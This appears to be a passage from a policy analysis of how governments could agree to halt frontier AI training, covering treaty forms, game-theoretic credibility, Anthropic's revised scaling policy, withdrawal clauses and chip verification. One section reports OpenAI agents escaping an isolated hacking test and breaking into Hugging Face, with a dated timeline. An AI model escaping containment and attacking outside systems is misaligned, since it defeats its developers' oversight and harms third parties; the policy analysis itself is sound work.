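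A conditional halt would therefore do better as an agreement approved by ordinary law than as a treaty. A president couldn't easily agree to one alone, because the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 requires a treaty or an act of Congress before the United States accepts militarily significant limits on its armaments, and senators would certainly argue that advanced AI counts. A shelf-ready draft needs none of these votes until a crisis, when eleven more frightened senators might vote yes. Public opinion already leans that way, with 64% of American adults saying in a poll cited by IBTimes UK that AI was developing too quickly.

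### Would a crisis create the will?

Chatham House forecasts that a crisis could break the deadlock, based on three earlier crises. It concludes that the response to the 2007–08 financial crash succeeded because four conditions held at once: the harm hit all the major powers, institutions already existed, people agreed about the causes, and a few officials had the authority to act quickly. The table compares the three crises on these conditions.

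| | Financial crisis, 2007–08 | WannaCry, 2017 | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared harm | Bank failures and frozen credit in all major economies | 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, hit at random | Millions of deaths worldwide, but governments blamed each other |
| Existing institutions | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | A new cyber security centre in Britain, nothing with jurisdiction internationally | A weakened World Health Organization |
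| Agreement about the cause | Yes | Yes, a known software flaw | No, governments disputed the origin and distrusted experts |
| Authority to act | Emergency powers for a few officials | Technical experts, mainly within countries | Each government went its own way |
| What followed | New rules for banks in many countries | British reforms, but very little between countries | A Pandemic Agreement with weak or non-binding commitments |

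Covid-19 is the most discouraging of the three because it shows that the size of a disaster is not enough to make governments prepare. Estimates of the extra deaths run from 19 to 36 million, yet governments built very little to deal with the next such threat.

Three cases can't show which of the four conditions matter. Suppose international reform follows a crisis whenever a particular set of these conditions holds. There are fifteen possible sets, from any single condition to all four. The financial crisis met every condition and Covid-19, on Chatham House's account, met none, so both fit all fifteen sets. Only WannaCry can rule any out. If it met just one condition internationally, agreement about the cause, it eliminates one set and leaves fourteen. If it met every condition except existing institutions, it leaves eight, all of which include institutions. That generous reading supports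 building institutions early, and institutions are also the condition governments can do most about before a crisis.

Chatham House also chose the cases for their variety, so they don't show how often crises lead to reform. It admits that people still dispute whether the financial response succeeded. The measures governments agreed after 2008 were also much milder than an AI halt. The international Basel III bank standards are not a treaty, and each country puts them into its own law. They do include a useful precedent for conditional rules, because a bank that scores above a set level for its importance to the financial system automatically has to hold more capital. But governments had just rescued the banks with public money and could set conditions in return, whereas AI companies haven't needed a rescue.

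In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Chief executives then called for a slower pace, Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, and Washington and Beijing agreed to an incident channel, but no government accepted a binding limit on training. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judged in September that major legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident, so the July attack was presumably too small. It also did not meet Chatham House's test of shared harm, because an American company's agents had attacked an American platform.

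A worse incident could fail in the same way. If an agent from B shuts down hospitals in A, the harm falls on one side, and B has a strong reason to dispute whose agent it was. Chatham House's conditions would be easier to meet if AI agents froze payments in both countries on the same morning, since finance ministries and central banks already know how to work together. But governments would probably respond with rules for AI in finance, and they would want a shelf-ready draft on payment systems.

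The other trigger in the example might not cause a crisis. An AI system that completes 45 of 50 research projects without human help hurts nobody that day, and the company that built it would probably announce the result as good news. A government that was counting on public alarm to get a draft halt through its legislature would still not have it. If A and B had already agreed that this result starts a halt, they would not need public alarm to get the treaty approved, though they might well need it to make themselves comply.

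## Would governments keep the promise when the moment came?

A and B could sign a halt in good faith and later refuse to carry it out. Different leaders may hold office by then, and their companies will have spent years preparing to train larger models. Even a government whose goals have not changed may find that it would now do better by breaking the promise.

### Houses on the flood plain

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government that picks the best available action at every moment can end up worse off than one that follows a fixed rule. This can happen even when everybody agrees on the goal and the government knows exactly what its policies will do, because people act today on what they expect the government to do later.

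One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government can announce that it will never pay for dams there, but once the houses exist, building dams is sensible. Builders know this, so they put up the houses and the government then builds the dams. Only a law against building houses there would prevent this.

If companies expect their government to give way when a conditional halt is triggered, they will go on building data centres for ever larger models. A halt would then leave all of that equipment idle, so the government would have a much stronger reason to give way than when it signed. If the companies believed in the halt, they would build less and the halt would cost less. A fall in the value of data centres before the trigger makes such a treaty hard to pass, but it is also a sign that companies take the treaty seriously.

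Governments do sometimes resist this kind of temptation, as with patents, Kydland and Prescott's other example. Once a drug has been invented, the public would gain if the state cancelled the patent and let every factory make it. States rarely do, because the law protects patents and cancelling one would discourage future inventors. An AI halt might happen only once, so a government would have less reason to worry about how breaking it would affect the next one.

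### What A and B would gain by cheating

We can use invented numbers to show when governments A and B would keep the promise. Once the trigger has come, each gets 3 points if both halt and 1 if both train. If only one trains, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If either trains, there is also a chance of a disaster in which each would lose 20 points.

If B halts, A gets 3 by halting too. If A trains alone, it gets 4 minus 20 times the chance of disaster. That comes to 2 at a 10% chance, so A keeps its promise, and 3.6 at a 2% chance, so A breaks it. A does better by breaking its promise whenever the chance of disaster is below 5%.

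A could therefore sign when its officials put the risk at 10% and cheat two years later because they now put it at 2%. Their estimate might have fallen because safety methods had improved, or only because nothing had gone wrong in those two years. A could also cheat without any change in the estimate, because halting would leave its data centres idle. If A lost 1.5 points by leaving them idle, halting would be worth only 1.5 points, and A would train even at a 10% risk.

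Fear of disaster isn't enough to make A halt if A expects B to train anyway. Suppose the risk is 10% when one side trains and 12% when both do. If both train, each gets 1 minus an expected loss of 2.4, or −1.4. If A halts alone, it gets 0 minus an expected loss of 2, or −2. Neither side gains by halting alone, because that removes only the 2 percentage points of risk that its own training adds, but both would be far better off if they halted together.

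How sure A needs to be about B depends on the risk. The table assumes, as above, that a second side's training raises the risk by a fifth.

| Chance of disaster if one side trains | A's points if B halts | A's points if B trains | How sure A must be that B will halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 for halting, 3.6 for training | −0.4 for halting, 0.5 for training | A trains however sure it is |
| 6% | 3 for halting, 2.8 for training | −1.2 for halting, −0.4 for training | 79% |
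| 10% | 3 for halting, 2 for training | −2 for halting, −1.4 for training | 38% |
| 20% | 3 for halting, 0 for training | −4 for halting, −3.8 for training | 6% |

A terrified government will halt even if it has only a slim hope that the other side will too, but a moderately worried one needs to be nearly certain. Good monitoring therefore matters most when governments are moderately worried, and those that haven't suffered a disaster will probably be moderately worried at most.

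Monitoring can help even when both governments think the risk is low, because A trains alone only until B notices and restarts. Suppose the risk is 2% and points build up evenly over a six-month halt. A earns points at a rate of 3.6 while it trains alone and 0.5 once B restarts, compared with 3 for keeping the promise. A gains by cheating only if B fails to respond for nearly five months. But this assumes that a head start of a few weeks is worth only a few weeks' points. If the AI can speed up its own development, those weeks might decide who leads for years, and A might cheat.

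### Tying hands and sinking costs

A government can also make the promise more believable by changing what it would lose by breaking it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can convince other states that they mean what they say. They can tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for abandoning, or they can sink costs by paying up front for something, such as mobilising troops, whatever happens afterwards. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the first idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who used game theory in the 1950s to study how the United States could make its threats of war believable.

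In the example, if A lost 0.7 points for breaking the treaty, training alone at a 2% risk would be worth 2.9 instead of 3.6, and A would halt. A penalty slightly above 1 point would make A keep the promise even if it saw no danger. Spending 0.7 points on inspectors beforehand would not change A's choice, because A loses that money whether it halts or trains.

Spending money beforehand can still show that A is sincere, but the sum has to be large. A government that fears a 10% risk gains 4.4 points if a real halt replaces a race. One that sees a 2% risk, and plans to cheat while B halts, gains about 3.1 points from fooling B. Only spending more than 3.1 points would deter the cheat, which is most of what the halt is worth to the honest government.

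In Fearon's model, leaders also did better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands made war more likely. The danger for AI would be a false alarm, since the penalties that deter A from breaking a necessary halt would also deter it from leaving a pointless one. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies the same distinction to international institutions, which can create commitments or serve as costly signals. Drafters should know which purpose a clause serves, because an expensive joint laboratory, for example, may show goodwill without making cheating any less attractive.

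Voters may do little to stop a government from breaking its promise. Most American adults in the poll reported earlier thought AI was developing too quickly, so a president who broke a halt might well lose support. But he could say that China had cheated first, and many people would believe him. Scholars also disagree about how much breaking a promise hurts the leaders of a one-party state at home. A trade penalty would be more dependable, as long as someone imposed it.

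European governments have made this kind of promise about their budgets. In 1997 they agreed that members of the future euro area would face fines for excessive deficits, normally those above 3% of national income. Germany had pushed for the rule, but by 2003 both Germany and France were over the limit, and that November the finance ministers voted to suspend the procedure against them. The European Union later changed the voting rules so that penalties go ahead unless a large majority blocks them. But in 2016 it found that Spain and Portugal had done too little about their deficits and set both fines at zero.

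The threshold was a published number, and hardly anyone disputed that the countries had crossed it. The fines failed because the governments that had to impose them didn't want to. An AI treaty has one advantage here, because A's cheating would hurt B and B would be keen to respond. But B's easiest response is to start training again, which ends the halt.

### The poker-chip experiments

Fear of the danger can sometimes keep a group cooperating without any penalties. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested when it does and found that groups nearly always cooperated to avoid a dangerous threshold when they knew where it was. Not knowing how bad crossing it would be made little difference. When groups didn't know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed.

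Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the point at which it does. They put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. A student's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid each of the ten players 5 cents. If the group bought too few chips to reach the threshold, every player lost €15. Each student also received €20 that they couldn't spend on chips, so nobody could lose money overall.

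Each student first proposed a target for the group and pledged an individual amount. The pledges weren't binding, but everyone saw them. The students then bought their chips, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the actual threshold. The threshold was always 150 chips on average, but the range it could fall in varied, with ten groups for each range.

| Where the threshold could fall | Groups that were certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
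|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 (the other six had at least a 30% chance) | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

The collapse comes between the second and third rows, as the economists had predicted. An expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and pays back 5 cents, so the net cost is 95 cents. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of 10 chips, and the group is already inside that range, one more chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by a tenth. That is worth €1.50, so buying the chip makes sense. If the range is 20 chips, the same chip is worth only 75 cents, so a selfish player keeps the money and hopes that others will pay. Buying stops being worthwhile when the range exceeds about 15.8 chips.

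The experimenters had assigned the students to groups at random, so the students in some groups weren't more honest than those in others. They kept their pledges when doing so was in their interest. That is discouraging for a conditional halt, because governments don't know where the danger from AI begins. In the experiment, crossing the line brought the loss automatically. The clause written for A and B has a precise trigger, 45 research projects out of 50, but reaching the forty-fifth project doesn't automatically cause a disaster, so A and B would still have to guess where the real danger begins.

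Better tests of AI models would help, but perhaps less than one might hope. In the experiment, narrowing the range from 100 chips to 30 removed most of the uncertainty, yet no group avoided the catastrophe. Climate Central, an American climate news organisation, reported Barrett's view that scientists will never get the uncertainty about climate thresholds close to zero. AI researchers seem even further from doing so. For such cases, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend deliberate enforcement, modelled on the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with countries outside the agreement. An AI treaty would need to set its own limit and penalise countries that cross it, because nobody can locate the real danger threshold.

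A bigger danger would also help. By the same formula, even the widest range would have supported cooperation if each player had stood to lose at least €95 instead of €15. So someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone should be willing to halt even if the threshold is very vague, though a minister who expects an expensive series of cyberattacks probably wouldn't be.

The experiment makes cooperation look harder than it would be for A and B, for two reasons. Each student made one decision without seeing what the others had bought, whereas A and B could watch each other for years and respond. Two governments may also find it easier to trust each other than ten strangers do, although the dividing line in the formula doesn't depend on the number of players.

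Other differences make the experiment too optimistic. Every student knew the size of the loss and the range of the threshold, and nobody could claim that the threshold didn't exist. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the players who didn't know how bad the loss would be shared that uncertainty, while Washington and Beijing may have very different beliefs about the danger. A student who let others pay also saved only a few euros, whereas a government that trains AI while others hold back might gain lasting power over its rival.

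### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

The closest thing to a real test in AI comes from a company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a stated level of dangerous capability, the company would need stricter safeguards. If those weren't ready, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted by PC Gamer.

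Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and greatly narrowed the promise. The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay development over catastrophic risk in two situations. In the first, it has, or will soon have, a model able to speed up AI research dramatically, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead. In the second, all the competitors with such models can make a strong case that their own are safe, and Anthropic will delay until it matches them. A July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

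Anthropic's main reason is that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, since the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. This is A's position when it halts while B trains, and the calculation above gives the same result. Anthropic's announcement (2026) gives other reasons too. The thresholds proved far more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had done little, and some of the strictest safeguards seemed impossible for one company to achieve alone.

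Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, write that the old policy also gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold. Reaching one would have required very costly safeguards or a pause. They mention that Holden Karnofsky, whose essay for the Carnegie Endowment explained if-then commitments, led the work on the new version.

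According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely see the change as a broken promise, and some now regard all such commitments by AI developers as worthless. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told TIME the company seemed to be moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with capabilities. Semafor reported that one of Anthropic's board members defended the new flexibility as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase is close to Fearon's, and it roughly describes what many people thought the company had done.

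Williams and Freund are less harsh, and point out that the old policy always contained an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency caused by a reckless competitor, but a later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They already doubted that the company would pause, and on balance they would rather it openly drop the promise than keep one it wouldn't honor. They still regret the loss of the pause, which would have been a believable signal that the company took the danger seriously.

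This record is weak evidence of whether a developer would keep a promise that also bound its rivals, because Anthropic never had such a promise. Anthropic later delayed its next model by at least six weeks without having promised to, but it chose the timing and length itself. The other difficulties would also arise under a treaty. If the company's own staff couldn't tell whether their models had crossed a line, two rival governments will struggle to do so. A government facing an expensive halt also has the same incentive to avoid finding that the trigger has been met.

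Anthropic changed its policy before it reached the higher levels, so it never had to defy a pause that was already due. Governments would probably do something similar and ask to renegotiate when the test scores started to climb. A treaty makes this harder because A needs B's agreement to change the terms, whereas Anthropic's board could approve the new policy by itself. However, A can still leave the treaty without B's agreement.

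### Leaving the treaty

Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw. Under the 1968 non-proliferation treaty, a state can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced that it was leaving in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The United States gave six months' notice in December 2001 that it would leave its treaty with Russia limiting missile defences. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally bars withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state leaving under either exception must give a year's notice.

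Without the withdrawal clause, governments would be much more reluctant to sign an AI treaty. An open departure also does less harm than secret cheating, because B can start training on the same day A leaves. At a 2% risk, A would get 0.5 points for leaving openly and 3 for staying, so it would leave only if it expected to do unusually well in the race that followed. Unfortunately, the country in the lead could well expect that.

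The main danger is that governments will leave before an emergency, because a rule against leaving during one gives them a reason to go early. The 1997 treaty banning landmines lets a state leave on six months' notice, but the withdrawal can't take effect while that state is at war. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice while they were still at peace, because they feared Russia.

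An AI treaty needs a withdrawal notice period longer than the likely gap between the warning and the halt. Suppose models take six months to get from 25 research projects, where the warning level begins, to 45, where the halt begins. With three months' notice, B can watch the scores rise and still leave before the halt. With twelve months' notice, B is bound for at least the first six months of the halt, even if it gives notice on the day of the warning. MIRI's draft already requires twelve months' notice. It also requires a state to give up its chips before leaving. A state determined to leave might refuse, but other members would then have clear evidence of a breach.

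Governments can also pass domestic laws that make an agreement harder to leave. American presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, but a law from December 2023 forbids the president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could attach the same condition to an AI agreement, though no court has yet ruled on whether such a condition is valid.

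### How much each approach commits anyone

The three approaches differ greatly in what a government would be breaking. Suppose A's companies keep training after an AI system has completed the 45 projects.

| Approach | What A has broken | What A stands to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Shelf-ready draft | Nothing, if the draft is still unsigned | Some embarrassment, if its ministers had praised the draft in public |
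| Conditional agreement | A treaty in force, and its own law if the legislature has written the halt into it | B's restraint, its reputation, and whatever penalties the treaty and the law contain |
| Step-by-step approach | Nothing, since the small agreements don't cover training | Perhaps the small agreements, if B drops them in reply |

A conditional agreement commits its members most, but it also gives them the longest time to change their minds. Governments that sign a shelf-ready draft during a crisis make the promise while frightened and start keeping it soon afterwards. In the example, they would both sign and halt at a 10% risk.

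But a halt has to last after the fear that produced it fades. After a quiet year, officials might put the risk at 2% while the treaty still kept their companies idle, and they would then be as tempted to cheat as under a conditional agreement. A draft should therefore include penalties and a long notice period for withdrawal from the start. Frightened governments may accept terms they would otherwise negotiate away, but they are unlikely to think of adding them during a crisis.

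Step-by-step agreements don't commit anyone to a halt, but they can give A some of the confidence in B that a halt requires. In the earlier calculation, A's confidence in B rose only from 50% to 63% after B kept five very easy promises. If that confidence is a fair guide to whether B would halt, 63% is less than the 79% that A needs at a 6% risk. When B kept one promise that was hard to keep, A's confidence rose to 83%, which is enough.

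## How quickly could each approach take effect?

A government that fully intends to stop its companies can still act too late, because each step of the response takes time. After an AI system does something dangerous, somebody has to notice, and investigators have to establish what happened and whose system it was. Ministers then have to decide on a response, and the state has to consent to it in law, usually by signing and ratifying an agreement. Finally, officials have to send orders to companies and check that they obey. The three approaches remove different parts of this delay in advance.

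| Part of the delay | Shelf-ready draft | Conditional agreement | Incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | No help | Faster, if the treaty requires regular tests and reports | Faster for the second government, once the first one knows |
| Establishing what happened | No help | Faster, if the treaty names investigators and sets deadlines | Somewhat faster, because officials can ask each other |
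| Deciding | Faster, because the wording exists | Mostly done, except for deciding whether the trigger has occurred | No help with a halt |
| Consenting in law | No help | Done | No help with a halt |
| Carrying it out | No help, unless governments prepare separately | Faster, if inspectors are already at work | No help with a halt |

The conditional agreement would take effect fastest, but only if it contains more than a promise to halt. Without tests, reports or inspectors, it would remove the legal delay and most of the political delay, but the other delays would be as long as before.

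### The Hugging Face attack, date by date

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how long the early steps can take. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an isolated environment when the agents escaped and broke into the platform. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* dates the attack to 11 July and reports that Hugging Face ended it two days after detecting it.

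Noticing the attack was therefore quicker than identifying who was responsible. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company had gone to the police but didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day to ask about the attack, apparently without suspecting its own models.

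According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found signs of an intrusion in its own systems on 19 July and began cancelling the affected login credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some too, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and only then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. It had taken nine days from the start of the attack to connect the agents to their owner, even though OpenAI had its own records to search. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July.

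Details of the attack took longer to emerge. On 24 July neither company had disclosed its exact date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Hugging Face's first notice had described access to a limited set of internal data. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, explains that the company's fuller account of 27 July added findings about customers' content, and that on 30 July it corrected what it had published about the role of outside organisations. An official who had assessed the seriousness of the attack on 16 July would have had to reassess it on 27 July.

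The independent reports by METR and the research organisation Redwood Research, totalling 91 pages, came out on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began, alongside OpenAI's own 37-page report. OpenAI had asked the outside researchers to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A wider investigation would probably have taken longer.

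In the real attack, an American company's agents broke into an American platform. To compare the three approaches, suppose the company was in B and the platform in A, with every date the same. Suppose also that a conditional agreement counted the attack as serious. That is generous to the agreement, since the attack didn't shut down anything like a hospital. The agreement gives the two governments 14 days to reach a finding and companies 7 days to stop training, as in the earlier clause for A and B.

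| Date | What people knew | Stored draft | Signed conditional agreement | Working incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July | Hugging Face had ended the attack, but the public hadn't heard of it | Nothing | Nothing | A could warn B, if the platform had told A's government |
| 16 July | An AI agent had attacked, and nobody knew whose it was | A could propose the text, but couldn't say that B's company was to blame | A could require companies in both states to search their records | A could ask B whether the agents came from there |
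| 20 July | OpenAI found that its agents were likely responsible | A could press B with a much stronger case | The 14 days for a finding begin | B could tell A a day before the public knew |
| 10 August | Both companies had published accounts | Ministers might still be debating whether to use the text | Companies in A and B stop training | Officials could compare evidence |
| 26 August | METR, Redwood and OpenAI had published their reports | A and B could negotiate from an agreed set of facts | The halt is 16 days old, and the reports help to decide whether it should continue | Officials could discuss how to prevent a repeat |
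| Late September | Washington and Beijing had announced a channel | The text might be ready to sign, if A and B moved faster than governments did after Chernobyl | The halt is in its seventh week | It would have been in use for over two months |

None of the approaches could have stopped this attack, which was over by 13 July. A halt on training could at most have made the next one less likely. It might not have done even that, because OpenAI was testing these models when they escaped, and the halt wouldn't cover tests.

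The channel would have been most useful between 16 and 20 July, when nobody knew whose agents they were. A question from A might have led B's companies to check their records up to four days sooner. The channel could also have kept A from mistakenly blaming B's army, which would have been worse than the delay. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that if agents got into sensitive infrastructure in the United States or China, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack.

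The actual channel is far from this, since neither government had said publicly by mid-November who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The date of the halt under the conditional agreement depends on which evidence its drafters accept. If the company's own finding of 20 July is enough, training stops on 10 August. If the 14 days begin only when independent investigators report, training stops on 16 September, more than five weeks later. No change in the legal form would shorten that delay.

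A company acting alone can move faster than any of these approaches. By 28 July OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the unreleased model involved and barred its researchers from using it. Anthropic needed nobody else's consent when it postponed training its next model in November, but it could also choose what to leave out of the pause. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledges smaller internal research continues.

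### What a delay costs

One way to estimate how much a delay matters is to look at AI models' time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Fudan University's summary of a report Anthropic published in June 2026, the time horizon doubles about every four months. Models could handle tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and later models reached about 12 hours.

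If the horizon doubles every four months, a delay of *m* months multiplies it by 2 to the power *m*/4. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion, gives slower doubling times for AI capabilities, of seven months in software development and five in cybersecurity. The table applies all three rates to a delay of one month, roughly what the conditional agreement needed above, and to two delays from earlier treaties.

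| Delay | Doubling every 4 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (the conditional agreement above) | 1.2 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 5 months (from the Chernobyl explosion to the signing of the warning convention) | 2.4 times | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 15½ months (from the adoption of the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to its entry into force in January 1989) | 15 times | 8.6 times | 4.6 times |

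At the fastest rate, models that could do a 12-hour task when the crisis began could do a 29-hour task after five months. After fifteen and a half months they could do one that takes a person more than four working weeks. Governments would be bringing into force a treaty they wrote for much weaker systems.

A model that can do tasks fifteen times as long isn't fifteen times as dangerous, and it may still fail half of them. Danger may depend on abilities that task length doesn't measure, such as whether a model can hide what it is doing. If the dangerous level is far off, a year's delay may do no harm, but if it is a month away, even the conditional agreement is barely fast enough. The trend could slow during the delay, perhaps because frightened companies hold back on their own, or it could speed up. Going from four minutes to 12 hours takes about seven and a half doublings. At one doubling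 every four months, that would have taken 30 months, but models got there in about two years.

A late halt may also be harder to enforce. *AI breakout time*, a post on LessWrong, applies a term from nuclear diplomacy to AI. In the nuclear case, breakout time is how long a country would need to make a bomb if it stopped obeying the rules. Each new AI model speeds up work on its successor, so the last fifth of the way to dangerous abilities should go faster than the fifth before it. The later a pause begins, the sooner a cheat could reach the dangerous level, which leaves inspectors less time to catch it. If that is right, a treaty that takes effect a year late needs better inspections than one that takes effect now.

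### Applying a treaty before it is in force

Governments can shorten the legal delay by applying a treaty provisionally. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. A stored draft could state that its halt applies provisionally from the day of signature, so the halt would not have to wait for the treaty to enter into force.

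On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria formally agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September. Under the convention's rules, its membership would begin thirty days later, but Syria declared that it would apply the convention provisionally until then. On 27 September the organisation that runs the convention set a timetable for destroying the weapons, and its inspectors were in Damascus by 1 October. By the end of that month they had confirmed that the equipment at Syria's declared production sites no longer worked.

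The whole sequence took 71 days. The United States and China announced a channel about 76 days after the Hugging Face attack began, and it still had no staff at that point.

But provisional application let inspectors start only about two weeks before the convention formally bound Syria. Far more time was saved because the convention had been in force since 1997, an organisation with trained inspectors already existed, and Syria was under threat of attack. The quick start didn't guarantee Syria's honesty either, since international investigators later blamed its government for another sarin attack in April 2017.

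Provisional application can also last a long time. Countries began applying the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally in 1948, while they waited for a planned trade organisation that was never created. It still applied only provisionally when the World Trade Organization took over in 1995.

The main obstacle to provisional application is domestic law. An American president can provisionally apply only the terms he already has the power to carry out, so he would still need Congress if stopping companies required a new law. Some treaties apply provisionally only as far as each country's laws allow, but this can cause disputes. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty on those terms in 1994, never ratified it and stopped applying it in 2009. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, and the two sides then spent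 years in Dutch courts arguing about what the limitation meant. The case may make some governments hesitate to apply an AI halt before their parliaments have voted.

A state can normally stop provisional application just by giving notice, so a draft that takes effect on signature also needs its own notice period.

### Letting a body decide

Governments can also agree in advance to let a smaller body make binding decisions. The United Nations Security Council is the most powerful example. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it required every member state to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. No parliament had to ratify the resolution, because every member had accepted the Council's powers when it joined the UN. Many countries still had to pass laws to carry it out, which took some of them years.

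The Council could in theory order a halt to AI training just as quickly. But the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so it could act only if both already agreed, and its speed would then depend mostly on them.

A treaty can delegate narrower decisions. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments are the obvious model, except that they take effect only after six months' notice. An AI treaty could set the notice at a week, since a company can stop a training run much faster than a factory can switch to a new gas. Governments will probably delegate only decisions whose limits they can foresee, such as lowering a compute threshold within a fixed range. They will be much more reluctant to delegate the power to order a halt.

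Delegation mostly helps treaties that are already in force. The body named in a shelf-ready draft can't decide anything until governments have brought the draft into force or applied it provisionally.

### When hardware takes longer than law

Even if A and B could consent to a halt in an afternoon, each would still need to know that the other had stopped. In early October 2026 a group of 26 researchers proposed doing this with computer chips, in what they call a "hardwired pause". Today's AI chips can both train models and run finished ones, which is called inference. Under the proposal, chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train new models and replace them with inference-only chips, which could run approved models but would be of no practical use for training. People could keep using AI while nobody built more powerful systems, perhaps for ten years.

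Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and one of the researchers, told Nautilus that such a chip would restrict operations needed for training and specialise in those needed for inference. Some versions would have an approved model built permanently into the circuits. Three of the researchers wrote in Mint (*Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*) that companies already make chips for single models, but new models replace old ones so fast that these chips aren't very attractive to buyers.

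The proposal relies on the small number of companies that can make advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, sells the most advanced machines for printing them, and one German company makes the mirrors inside those machines. *The Closing Window (2026)*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, finds that tracking new chips looks considerably easier than tracking those already sold. Each month of delay therefore adds to the number of chips that are harder to track.

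A treaty can't produce inference-only chips by itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* rates making them as moderately feasible and estimates that it would take one to four years. Engineers could probably adapt some of today's inference chips for training without much effort, so new ones would need a design that made training particularly inefficient.

Until enough of the new chips exist, governments would have to control the old ones. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, writes that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing AI chips. He helped write the proposal and campaigns for a pause, so other researchers should check that figure. William Fithian, a statistician who also worked on the proposal, gives a plausible reason for optimism, which is that AI chips are expensive and companies that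 buy them want the tax deductions, so the purchases leave records.

Finding the chips would still take time. MIRI's draft allows 120 days after entry into force to find the large clusters, which is long enough for the time horizon to double if training continues. Inspectors would then need to check what the chips were doing, and Fithian admits that the tools for this are still in development. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research (2026)* adds that such checks work only on chips that inspectors can monitor, so they can't rule out training in a secret data centre.

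Cheating is harder than this suggests because modern training runs are so large. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced public model. Someone with a tenth as many chips would need roughly three to five years for the same run. Better training methods would shorten that time, possibly by a great deal over a ten-year pause. In the first months, though, inspectors could limit their search to very large fleets of chips.

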